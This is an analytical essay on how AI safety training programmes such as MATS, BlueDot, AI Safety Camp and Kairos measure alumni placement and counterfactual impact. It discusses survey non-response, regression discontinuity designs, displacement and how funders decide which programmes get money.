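AI Safety Camp's survey has a much lower response rate. Arb Research received answers from 24 of 249 participants. Seventeen of the 24 (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. Depending on what the other 225 were doing, the rate for all participants could be from 7% to 97%.

A programme can reduce this problem by looking people up. MATS said in 2024 that it was researching where each of its alumni worked, since this information was usually public. BlueDot and Kairos did much the same. Searches have a different bias from surveys. They are more likely to miss successes, because a programme may count someone with a sparse or outdated online profile as having left the field. An outdated profile can also hide a departure.

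ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England, has had more than 200 fellows. Its *Alumni outcomes* page lists 27 of them, or about 13%, at organisations working on AI risk. ERA describes the list as a selection, so the true share is probably higher. At least one entry is outdated. A 2023 fellow is listed at the Centre for the Governance of AI but, according to a profile higher up the same page, now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

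ML4Good runs free eight-day residential bootcamps for about 20 people at a time and has dealt with non-response more openly than most. Its impact assessment (ML4Good, 2026) gives the survey's response rate and estimates outcomes for people who did not answer. ML4Good chose its measures before sending out the survey, which made it harder to pick whichever result looked best afterwards. It also included all its costs in the cost per outcome. The assessment does not compare participants with rejected applicants, but ML4Good intends to do this for its next class.

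A job in AI safety is a reasonable measure of success for these bootcamps. ML4Good's founder had also tried hackathons, talks and online courses. Carolina Oliveira, who worked at ML4Good at the time, told Gaspar in an interview that the bootcamp had proved the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full time.

### What AI Safety Camp's publications show

For its main estimate, Arb Research relied on publications instead of the survey. It looked up all 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. These camps were online and had ended long enough ago for people to have published more work. The results depend on how much Arb Research required:

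- 67 people had written something about AI or AI safety, including forum posts.
- 48 had a publication on AI or AI safety.
- 21 had published nothing before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting their camp project.
- 8 of those 21 had little earlier research experience in related fields and had plausibly changed careers.

The last group is 8% of participants. Arb Research used this figure to estimate, with 70% confidence, that a future camp would turn 5–10% of its participants into researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field. With 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost $6,000 to $60,000. Arb Research's preferred range is $12,000 to $30,000.

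The tenfold range in cost comes mostly from the budget, which varies by a factor of five. The estimated number of researchers the camp produces varies only by a factor of two, but it is less certain than this range suggests because it depends on judgements about eight careers. Counting two more or two fewer people would have changed the rate from 8% to 10% or 6%.

Counting publications also misses much of the field, because people who run an office, advise a ministry or write software for a safety team may never publish. The 48 would also include anyone with a paper on ordinary machine learning. Arb Research did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research.

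The organisers' own list of positions provides a rough check on the survey. It contains 47 positions from all the camps: 22 jobs, 13 founder roles, one contract, seven internships and four research scholarships. Even if each went to a different person, they would cover only 19% of the 249 participants, compared with the survey's 71%. The list leaves out many PhD students and independent researchers, and the survey counts side projects, so neither figure gives the share with full-time work.

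Two of the 13 founders on the list started Arb Research itself. As its directors, they commented on the assessment before publication, as did the camp's organisers. Another researcher, Sam Holton, carried out the investigation independently. Holton had expected almost everyone to be heading for AI safety already and was surprised to find clear examples of people who had changed direction.

### Which outcomes count

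Programmes differ in how they count alumni who work at AI companies. MATS alumni on safety teams at these companies generally described their work as alignment or control, and some also selected capabilities. Kairos counted only people at organisations it considered committed to the field's mission, which it called a relatively high bar. MATS's method would probably give a higher rate than Kairos's for the same alumni.

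Some programmes also count alumni who moved on to another training programme. ML4Good names MATS among the leading organisations where its alumni have taken up roles, alongside the European Commission and the UK AI Safety Institute. Some of those alumni may be MATS staff, but anyone who went there as a fellow was still in training. Getting someone into MATS is a real achievement for an eight-day bootcamp, but it is a different result from getting them a permanent job.

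One reader of the AI Safety Camp assessment described going through three programmes. The reader left a job and spent four months on a camp project while taking the course that became BlueDot's. They then did two phases of MATS and about a year of independent research, and had funding for another eight and a half months. AI Safety Camp, BlueDot and MATS could each report this person as a success, but all three would have to remove them from their counts if the funding ran out and no job followed.

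Placement rates also depend on who takes part. An organiser of AI Safety Camp pointed out that it attracts some established academics and software engineers who want to try safety research while keeping their jobs. Many of them may never have planned to move, so counting them as failed placements would make the camp look worse than it is. MATS is full-time and its participants have often already done other training, so its alumni should find safety jobs more often even if the two programmes are equally good.

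### How many people stay

Almost all these figures describe people at a single date, so they give little information about how long anyone stays. Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 alumni work in the field after one year. Over the next two years, 20 of those 80 leave and the other 20 alumni find safety jobs. The programme can still report a placement rate of 80%, although a quarter of the people it first placed have left the field.

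BlueDot's study is one of the few to count people about two years after their course, but it does not show whether the 123 people it found in the field had been there throughout. MATS's 2024 survey reports a single rate for people who finished their programme less than a year earlier and people who finished more than two years earlier. Chris Clay collected more than 600 public profiles from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% of fellows stay in the field.

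Independent researchers may be the most likely to leave AI safety, because their grants run out. About 21 of MATS's respondents were independent researchers in 2024. Some may since have joined research organisations, and others may have returned to ordinary software jobs. A new survey of all alumni would mix them with hundreds of more recent fellows, so MATS could learn more by looking up those 21 people again.

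People can also leave a job without leaving the field. Seven of the 47 positions on AI Safety Camp's list were at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. Anyone still there had to find another post, whether or not they had lost interest in AI safety. The ERA fellow who moved from a research centre to Microsoft still works on AI governance, and whether they count as having stayed in the field depends on how the programme defines it.

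People may now be entering the field faster. Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start doing useful work, and now estimates five to nine months. It thinks the main reason is a stronger sense of urgency, which has led some people to leave university or well-paid jobs. The estimate covers only roughly the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder participants, so it does not justify a nine-month cut-off for everyone. Faster entry would raise placement rates measured soon after a programme, even if no more people entered in the long run.

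### Which figures can be compared

Comparisons are safest between people in the same dataset. Among respondents to MATS's 2024 survey, for example, people with alignment jobs or internships outnumbered independent researchers by about five to three. In Arb Research's counts, fewer than a third of the camp participants who had written about AI started publishing only after the camp.

The BlueDot and MATS rates are not directly comparable, because BlueDot's 36% covers everyone who received an offer, while MATS's 78% covers only alumni who answered a survey. If none of the alumni who didn't answer were working in AI safety, MATS's rate would also be 36%. At least some of them must have been, so MATS's rate was almost certainly higher than BlueDot's. But it is impossible to tell from the survey whether the gap was 10 percentage points or 50, and the range for MATS jobs and internships alone starts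 well below BlueDot's rate.

MATS's figures of 78% in 2024 and about 80% currently are not directly comparable, so they are not evidence of a steady rate. The 2024 figure comes from 72 survey responses and includes independent research. The current figure includes work in AI security, and the programme has now trained 446 people.

Talos reports the count behind its 70%, which is 58 out of 83 people. LASR Labs' 90% is harder to interpret, and in a class of 12 to 16, one person changes the rate by six to eight percentage points. The difference between the two rates could easily come from when each programme counted or which jobs it included, so the rates can't be used to rank the programmes.

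Kairos's figure cannot be ranked either, because it is a number of people, not a rate. Its 80 placements would be 8% of 1,000 participants but 16% of 500. SPAR alone expected to accept more than 500 people in its latest round, so including people still in training could change the rate a great deal. If Kairos counted everyone who had finished at least two years earlier, it could calculate a rate to compare with BlueDot's, although Kairos's stricter definition of a safety job would still make its rate look lower.

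## How many of them would have entered the field anyway?

No AI safety training programme has published a measurement of how many of its participants would have entered the field without it. A fellow who takes a job adds a worker to the field only if they would not have entered it otherwise and the employer would not have hired someone equally good. Researchers can study the first condition by following rejected applicants, but they have to ask employers about the second, displacement.

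### What participants report

So far, programmes have mostly put this question to their own alumni. In its 2024 survey, MATS found that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and someone who saw a one in five chance of that could reasonably choose "possibly". Smaller groups said that MATS brought their publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

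In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. At the time, MATS paid $4,800 a month. Thomas-Walters, whose 2026 audit examined how these programmes evaluate themselves, considers this possibly the most important figure in the survey, because people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. But people may also be willing to work unpaid because they expect the fellowship to change their prospects. The answer shows that these alumni were strongly motivated, which is compatible with the programme having a large or small effect on them.

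MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done instead, allowing more than one answer. Half said they might have done independent research that summer, 46% might have studied on their own, and 41% might have worked at a technology company. Many would therefore have spent the summer on something similar, with less help, but nobody knows how many would have had a safety job two years later.

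A few alumni thought the programme had set them back. One told MATS that the experience had slowed their involvement in AI safety and made them feel they had no place in the community. An estimate of counterfactual impact should subtract such cases, which a count of successes leaves out.

In the 2025 survey, MATS asked how the fellowship had helped. Thirty-two respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A fellow with better skills can do work they could not have done before. A résumé or a reference mainly helps a fellow beat other applicants, so it can greatly help that person's career while adding very little to the field.

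### The audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. The audit covered 17 of them, including BlueDot Impact, MATS, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows Program. Thomas-Walters used AI to search for published results, then checked every figure against the original page.

| What the programme published | Programmes, out of 17 |
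|---|---:|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a class began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the main figure | 2 |

Every programme that discussed its counterfactual impact relied on what participants said about it. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety course, pointed out in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so the organisers never learn which later steps they took because of the course. Chris Clay called the missing figure "The Golden Egg" and asked for help finding it. Clay's profiles are all of people who did a fellowship, so anyone who helps will also need records of people who didn't.

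The audit could count only what programmes publish, and some have surely done more in private. The gap in the public evidence is still striking, because most of these programmes score their applicants, reject the majority and keep their contact details. The rejected applicants would make a good comparison group.

Thomas-Walters also noticed that the programmes with the most money tended to publish the least. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, commissioned an outside assessment, while BlueDot has raised $35 million and does not explain how it calculates its placement rate. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp commissioned its study because it was struggling to raise money, an incentive that richer programmes did not have. MATS is an exception to the pattern. By Kidd's account it has the most money of these programmes, yet it has published more data than nearly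 all of them.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

The audit proposes a method called regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who only just got in with applicants who only just missed. It would work like this:

1. The researchers choose the outcome before they see any data. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
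2. The programme supplies each applicant's score, the score needed for admission, and a record of whom it admitted.
3. Someone who does not know which applicants got in looks up what they are all doing now, using public profiles and publication lists. The result then doesn't depend on who answers a survey.
4. The researchers plot the outcome against the score and fit one line to the applicants above the cut-off and another to those below it.
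5. They measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

In symbols, the researchers fit this equation to applicants near the cut-off:

outcome = a + b × distance + t × admitted + d × admitted × distance

The outcome is 1 for someone working in the field and 0 for anyone else. Distance is how far the applicant scored above or below the cut-off, and "admitted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for the rest. The terms with b and d account for applicants with higher scores tending to enter the field more often anyway. The coefficient t is the effect of admission on someone at the cut-off.

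Suppose 60% of applicants just above a programme's admission cutoff work in AI safety eighteen months later, compared with 45% of those just below it. The programme's effect at the cutoff is 15 percentage points, so about three quarters of the people just above it who work in AI safety would have done so anyway. The programme could still report a placement rate of 60%.

The comparison is fair only if people just above and just below the cutoff are similar, and there is some reason to think they are. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes near misses as suitable applicants the programme had no room for. LawrenceC collected one senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two people who eventually did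 best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If impressions are this unreliable, a difference of a fraction of a point between two applicants means little.

Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants, including some for ML4Good, objected that the admission cutoff is not always arbitrary. A bootcamp may admit everyone who reaches a fixed standard, taking 15 people one time and 25 the next. The method still works in that case, as long as staff do not raise the scores of people they like to get them over the cutoff. The same assessor expected the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates to be very similar.

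#### Finding enough people

The greater difficulty is getting enough applicants. A plain comparison of two groups needs about 170 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 60%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Fitting a separate slope on each side of the cut-off makes the estimate there less precise, so if scores are evenly spread, the study needs four times as many people, or about 680 a side.

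No single programme has that many people near its admission cutoff. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time, and LASR Labs takes fewer. If MATS compared the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list with 63 fellows it narrowly admitted, it could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

Thomas-Walters therefore recommends that each programme measure how far applicants fall above or below its own admission cutoff, and that researchers pool the results. If all 17 programmes took part, each would need about 40 people on each side of its cutoff, which LASR Labs could supply only by going back several years. Pooling would give an average effect across quite different fellowships and courses, so a funder could not use it to learn which of them worked. Researchers would also have to account for people who appear in the data more than once, perhaps just below the cutoff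 at MATS and just above it at another programme.

Researchers comparing applicants just above and below a cut-off would have to choose the cut-off carefully. At MATS, people who only just passed the score cut-off before mentor review had roughly a one in twelve chance of an offer. If a place raises someone's chance of entering the field by 15 percentage points, passing that cut-off raises it by just over one point, which is too small an effect for any realistic study to detect. It would be better to use the mentors' ranked lists and compare the last people to get offers with the first people on the waiting list.

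Programmes scored applicants to choose participants, so they cannot simply hand the scores to researchers. Thomas-Walters advises programmes to get fresh consent from past applicants or document a legitimate interest in the research, and to remove names before the analysis. Future application forms could include a consent box.

### What grant funders found

Research funders have used this method for years. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. The funder ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those above a strict cutoff. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

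Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Ten to sixteen years after the competition, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. Applicants ranked next to each other elsewhere in the ranking did not differ in this way, so the gap at the cutoff was probably due to the grant. But the grant brought no measurable gain in the winners' publications or citations.

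Part of the effect came from the losers' own decisions. Only 40% of them applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners, though they were no more likely to have left academia. Based on these figures, the difference in applications accounts for between a third and a half of the gap in later grants.

Some people have given up on AI safety after one rejection, so someone MATS rejects is not in the same position as someone who has never heard of it. If rejection discourages people, comparing applicants just above and just below the acceptance cutoff counts the harm to those rejected as part of the benefit to those accepted, which makes the programme look more useful than it is.

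The Dutch result was also unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. Across all applicants, 26% of those who had won an early grant went on to win a later one, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among applicants who scored close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap of about three percentage points before rounding. Most of the 11-point gap across all applicants therefore reflected existing differences between winners and other applicants. A fellowship that compared all its alumni with all its rejected applicants could easily overstate its effect by a similar amount.

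Even with about 1,700 people near the funding line, Traag and colleagues put the chance that the effect was zero or negative at about 9%. Most of the programmes they studied had no strict cut-off, so they estimated where the line was and used the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. AI safety programmes that admit people after a discussion would need a similar approach.

The same researchers found a problem with studies that follow only some of the rejected applicants. Earlier work had suggested that early rejection makes scientists better, because rejected applicants who applied again had more highly cited papers than winners who did. Traag and colleagues think it more likely that rejected applicants tended to apply again only if their work was already going well. A study of AI safety fellowships would have the same problem if it compared only alumni and rejected applicants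 who are still in the field, so it has to include the people who left.

#### When there is no usable line

Some programmes are too small, or select too informally, for a study that compares applicants just above and just below a cut-off. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, used a method that needs no cut-off. For British medical researchers who had reached the final stage of a funding competition, they estimated each person's chance of winning from age, earlier publications, past funding and other details. They then weighted the 408 winners and 406 losers so that the two groups were similar on those details.

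The winners received more research money afterwards, but overall they did not publish more or gain more citations. Women who won received more citations than women who lost, but there was no such difference among men. The weighting can only balance what the funder recorded. If the panel had noticed something else in an interview that also predicted success, its effect would be counted as part of the award's effect.

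Stavropoulou and Viney left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won a similar award elsewhere. A study of AI safety fellowships would face the same choice, because many people who narrowly miss one fellowship get into another. Excluding them removes some of the strongest unsuccessful applicants from the comparison, which makes the programme look more effective. Including them measures what the fellowship adds when others exist, which a funder needs to know when deciding whether to expand it. But it gives little evidence about what would happen if all the fellowships closed.

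These effect sizes cannot be applied to AI safety, because a grant supports someone who already has a research career, while a fellowship often introduces a newcomer to the field. But the grant studies show that winning a grant can change someone's career without changing their work, so researchers should look at both.

### A conference with a comparison group

The closest attempt in effective altruism concerned a conference. EAGx conferences are local events that the Centre for Effective Altruism supports. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who helped to organise the Australian one in September 2023, surveyed attendees before it and six months later. They put the same questions to people on the movement's mailing lists who had not attended. Their measure was the difference between two changes:

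effect = (attendees after − attendees before) − (others after − others before)

The surveys included 20 questions with numerical answers, on topics such as donations, friends in the movement and job applications. Seventy-eight people completed both surveys. Only donations showed a significant difference between attendees and non-attendees, of A$1,306, and it was almost certainly not a real effect. Attendees gave about the same as before, while non-attendees appeared to halve their giving, largely because some of them donate once a year in June and the second survey covered six months that didn't include June.

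The two groups differed from the start. Attendees had been to an average of 5.7 events in the previous six months and had 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 3.1 events and 4.9 friends for the others. One reader doubted that groups this different could be compared at all. Another pointed out that if the conference had a large benefit, attendees must have been about to lose almost exactly as much interest as it restored, which seems unlikely.

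The study could easily have missed a small benefit. A researcher who commented on it calculated that it had about a 23% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 points on its scales, roughly the effect of a fifth of attendees moving up one level. An 80% chance would have required about 200 people in each group. The Centre for Effective Altruism's events team welcomed the result but did not expect to change its strategy, because it thinks most of the value comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator. A survey of 38 attendees would probably miss them.

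Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested that a larger conference could take about 60 borderline applicants and admit half of them at random. That would remove the differences between the groups, though 30 people in each group would still be far too few to detect a modest effect. Their own study cost about A$4,000 and took 100 hours of work, so an AI safety programme could afford a much larger one.

### How programme leaders replied

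Kidd's main reply was that MATS exists to get strong people into AI safety quickly, and does not aim only for hires that would never have happened otherwise. It deliberately picks the best applicants, who would presumably take a better option, such as a full-time job at a safety organisation, if they had one. Kidd believes advanced AI may be only a few years away, so getting people into the field several months sooner matters.

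Thomas-Walters answered that speed makes the study easier, because researchers can compare how long each group took to find its first job, though they would need to check at several dates. If ten fellows each start work a year earlier than they would have, the programme has added ten years of work, even if a count three years later finds as many near misses as fellows in the field. Kidd is right that a single placement rate could miss this benefit. But MATS's evidence for it is still the alumni survey, in which about a quarter said the fellowship had brought a publication forward by a month or more.

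Another reader wanted MATS to go further and choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that mentors, who are unpaid volunteers, choose the fellows and would not accept people they had not picked. A weaker fellow could waste a leading researcher's time, and the most valuable results take 6 to 18 months after the fellowship to appear. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they do not apply to Thomas-Walters's proposal, which would use admission decisions that mentors have already made. MATS has run since 2021, so most of its classes finished long enough ago for those results to have appeared.

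Kidd also disclosed that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed evaluations of MATS that it never published. Kidd thought they might be better than an independent study, because few people know AI safety research well enough to judge this work. A critic replied that a funder picks the best grant available, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. Kidd later agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable and said the difficulty was hiring one. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished evaluations, which may be excellent, included a comparison group.

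A private study of past applicants would have a similar weakness. One reader noted that a programme could run the analysis and publish it only if the result was flattering. Thomas-Walters recommends publicly posting the definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data.

#### The best few participants

The assessor who had worked with ML4Good raised the strongest objection to the method itself. A bootcamp might admit 15 people but exist mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined. Comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates gives no information about those three, and there may be no rejected applicant who resembles them.

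Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference for applicants near the acceptance cutoff. Even if it has the most influence on whether those applicants enter the field, it may add more useful work by helping the best ones. Suppose an outstanding researcher does 20 times as much useful work a year as a typical one, and a fellowship gets them started three months sooner. That gain equals five years of typical work. If a typical fellow has a 15% chance of entering only because of the programme and would then work in the field for ten years, the expected gain is a year and a half. Other numbers could reverse the order, and no programme has measured either effect.

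Thomas-Walters accepts that a study of applicants near the admission cutoff cannot show whether a programme should exist. Such a study can help show whether a fellowship with 60 places should have 70, since the extra ten people would come from just below the cutoff. For the best participants, the evidence consists of cases such as Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation whose founder, Marius Hobbhahn, says it would not exist without MATS. A founder is well placed to judge that, and one such case could outweigh many ordinary placements. But MATS chose which cases to quote, so they cannot be used to estimate the programme's average effect.

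### Would someone else have filled the job?

Even a perfect comparison of applicants could miss displacement, in which fellows take jobs that other applicants would have gotten. For example, 100 people who narrowly won a fellowship and 100 who narrowly missed one might compete for the same 100 jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get 50. With it, the fellows have better résumés and get 60, leaving 40 for the others. The study would report an effect of 20 percentage points, but the fellowship raised the fellows' chances by only 10 points and lowered the others' by 10, and the field did not grow.

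None of the 17 programmes has published anything on this question. 80,000 Hours comes closest, with 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it was not otherwise considering. However, the next candidate on the organisation's list might have been just as good.

Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who else reached the final round and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Researchers could also record how long posts stay open, how often employers readvertise them and why searches fail. A long vacancy would suggest that a good newcomer adds to the field, while a final round with four suitable people would suggest displacement. Little of this information is public. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only outdated or unreliable sources for many questions about hiring. It also describes senior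 people as scarcer than junior researchers, which suggests that displacement is most common in the jobs that new fellows apply for.

Several readers thought programmes could help employers even when they add nobody to the field. Admission to a selective fellowship is a sign of ability, much like a degree from a well-known university, and it saves a small organisation from assessing hundreds of strangers. Thomas-Walters agreed, and proposed asking managers what it would have cost them to find the same person. Much of any such saving comes from selection, which happens before training starts. If the saving were the main benefit, a shared test for applicants might provide it for much less than a fellowship costs.

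Founders make this harder to estimate because they create jobs. A reader with a background in education assessment observed that universities train people largely for jobs that already exist, whereas in AI safety many jobs appear while fellows are still in training. If an alumnus starts an organisation and hires five people, those five don't displace earlier candidates, though they may leave other safety jobs to join. To count the workers added to the field, researchers would have to find out where the five came from and whether anyone replaced them.

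## How do these models decide which programmes get funded?

Funders have to choose between programmes without knowing how many people each one adds to the field. A funnel helps them combine their guesses into one number. The funder forecasts how many people a programme will move into useful work, leaves out those who would have got there anyway, multiplies by what one such move is worth, and divides by the cost:

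return = career transitions × extra share × value of one transition ÷ cost

It then compares the return with a minimum, usually called the bar.

Suppose a programme asks for $600,000 and expects 40 transitions, half of which would not happen without it. That makes 20 extra transitions at $30,000 each. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, sets its minimum social return on investment at around 2,000. It has explained that, for its global health and wellbeing grants, this means each dollar should do as much good as giving about $2,000 to someone in the United States who earns $50,000 a year. To meet that minimum, each extra transition in the example would have to do at least as much good as giving a total of $60 million to people with that income.

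The funnel can't measure the value of a transition, which depends on what a person will do over a whole career. Funders have to guess it, and doubling the guess raises the estimated return as much as doubling the number of transitions. A funder comparing similar programmes can avoid guessing by assuming that a transition is worth the same in all of them and ranking them by transitions per dollar.

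### Grants for careers in general

Coefficient Giving has described using this kind of ranking for careers in general rather than for AI safety. Its Effective Giving & Careers team funds organisations that help people into work on global health, animal welfare, climate and catastrophic risks. The *RFP on Effective Careers*, a request for proposals with an April 2026 deadline, put forecasts of impact and cost-effectiveness first among the factors the team would consider. The others were the strength of the plan, track record, room to grow and fit with existing grants.

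Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that the team received 474 applications and awarded $13.1 million to 28 organisations. The most common grants went to career advice programmes linked to effective altruism and to fellowships, in countries such as Sweden, France and Poland. The team explicitly judged these by how many high-impact transitions they could produce for their budget, and compared the result with its funding bar.

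The team expects the round's average return, weighted by grant size, to be about 5,500. It has estimates for about 85% of the grants and calls them early and uncertain. One optimistic guess can greatly raise such an average. For example, the average would also be 5,500 if one grant with a tenth of the money had an estimated return of 37,000 and all the others had 2,000.

The team had estimated a 25% chance of getting more than 40 applications. It had also expected most of the good applications to resemble effective altruism's career programmes, but many of the strongest came from organisations outside that movement, some of them new to the team. A funder that finds programmes mainly through people it knows could also be missing many AI safety programmes.

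In its strategy, *Going Bigger* (2026), the same Coefficient Giving team says it hopes for about 1,000 career changes a year across its grants within three to five years. The strategy leaves open how much to value different kinds of career change, and whether the team is being drawn towards work that is easier to evaluate. The team's other main activity is raising money for charities. Its grantees moved about $300 million in 2025, and those results can be measured in dollars. There is no such common unit for comparing a move from consulting to a vaccine charity with a move from law to climate policy.

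Most of the careers grants last one or two years and are not renewable by default, so many will end before anyone can see what careers participants settle into. Applicants also tracked outcomes in very different ways, and the team is considering common standards. One of its grants pays the ODI Fellowship, which places economists in the governments of poorer countries, to measure its long-term effects on careers and institutions.

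### The argument for AI safety grants

A separate capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving funds AI safety field-building. The team has 11 staff, works mostly on AI, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, over 11 times the total of the careers round. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications for training, events, groups, media, career advice and shared offices. One of its stated aims is to increase the number of careers devoted to these risks, but it doesn't give a funding bar or a target cost per career transition. The staff may still calculate a target cost privately. Some projects they want to fund, such as a documentary series or a book, would have no list of participants to follow up.

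Asya Bergal, a member of the team, gives the public argument for these grants in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. The argument is that someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend into safety work for life almost doubles their own lifetime contribution. Bergal notes that this depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and how easily they can persuade people of similar talent. The argument also assumes that the friend would not have entered the field anyway and does not displace someone just as good.

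The argument can hold even if those last two conditions are only partly met. Suppose a field-builder helps ten people into safety jobs in a year, 60% of them would have entered anyway, and half of the rest displace equally good candidates. Two extra people enter. If each works for ten years, the field gains 20 years of work for one year of the field-builder's time. Even if 95% would have entered anyway, it gains two and a half years. The case is much weaker if the newcomers are far less able than the field-builder, or if nearly all of them displace someone. The calculation also leaves out the programme's other costs.

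Bergal concludes that many recent hires at organisations such as Apollo Research, RAND and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help start capacity-building organisations, and would do more good that way. Bergal has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, supported the general case but did not know how many of those people were able to start such organisations. Shlegeris thought it very unclear whether Redwood or MATS had found the better way to increase safety research.

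The Center for AI Safety has published full cost-effectiveness models. Its estimates range from 4.7 quality-adjusted research years per $1 million for the Atlas Fellowship to 29,000 for a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A funder who took these figures literally would move money from teaching to social events. The models also assign no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so they can't be used to compare a research fellowship with one that places people in government.

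### What people in the field say influenced them

Bergal relies mainly on two Open Philanthropy surveys, along with many conversations, for evidence that programmes change careers. Both surveys covered catastrophic risks in general, including AI. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports the results of the first, from late 2020.

Open Philanthropy limited its survey to people whom it or its advisers considered likely to have especially valuable careers. As a test, it asked the advisers whether they would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being shut out of the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered. Each received $200 for the survey, which Rose estimated took about three hours. Advisers then weighted each respondent by the expected value of their career, so one person with a weight of 200 counted as much as two with weights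 of 100.

Since 90% of those invited answered the survey, non-response is a small problem, but the choice of whom to invite is a bigger one. The funder and its advisers could name only people they had heard of, who are more likely to have come through programmes the funder knows and supports. Some advisers also worked for organisations that the survey asked about.

The survey asked about 34 organisations, authors, groups and discussion sites. Asked what had increased the good they expected to do, respondents gave organisations 60–70% of the credit, written and other content 20–30%, and groups and discussion sites 10–20%. When they could also credit people they had talked to, they gave those people about 30%. The credit was spread more evenly than in a scenario Open Philanthropy had thought plausible, in which a few efforts would be more than 100 times as influential as the rest.

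University groups got 65–75% of the credit that went to groups of any kind. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone got 40–55%. Respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20 on average, and thought 16 would have been the best age for them. These results offer some support for funding student groups and starting early, but Rose calls the survey "primarily data about success stories". Funders can learn very little from it about people who began the same way and left, or whom a group put off altogether.

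In 2023 the funder asked 329 people to name their four most important influences without a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety (11%). Only 2% named MATS, but the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new. Bergal warns that the funder found some respondents through capacity-building organisations, and that people answering a funder's survey may think first of programmes it supports.

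To use the 25% in a grant decision, a funder also needs to know how many people have belonged to university groups. Suppose a quarter of the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counted in AI safety, about 275, had been members. The survey result would be the same whether 5,000 or 50,000 students had passed through the groups, but 5.5% of them would have entered the field in the first case and 0.55% in the second. At the same spending per student, each worker would have cost ten times as much in the second case.

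Bergal also asked several people about their careers, and calls the published accounts somewhat cherry-picked. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, mentioned Harry Potter fan fiction, a summer programme, Cambridge's effective altruism group, a call with 80,000 Hours and three internships. Nanda had nearly taken a job at a trading firm. If all of these influences were necessary, the summer programme, the student group and 80,000 Hours could each correctly claim that Nanda would not be in the field without them, but together they would have produced only one researcher.

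### How Kairos came to receive $50 million

The growth of Kairos shows how a funder can act on such evidence. Kairos started in mid-2024, and Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $886,285 that October, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*, which copies the funder's records.

In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its programme for university organisers and handed most funding for AI safety groups to Kairos. Open Philanthropy said it still valued the groups as highly, but thought organisers needed more active support than it had been able to give. Kairos promised to apply a similar funding standard and give similar amounts. Most groups would now pay their expenses with a card that had a spending limit instead of receiving a grant. The change also meant that the same organisation chose the groups, advised them and counted their successes.

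In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years, more than 50 times the 2024 grant and one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building. In its announcement, Kairos cited the growth of its programmes and the roughly 80 former participants it had identified in full-time safety jobs. It believes it was the main route into the field for a very large share of them, because it recruits people early, many had taken part in no other AI safety programme, and it surveys participants before and after its programmes.

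Those reasons are weaker evidence than a comparison with rejected applicants would be. Someone who took part only in SPAR may not have needed another programme because SPAR accepted them. Without SPAR, they might have taken BlueDot's course or applied to MATS. The announcement gives no figures from the before-and-after surveys.

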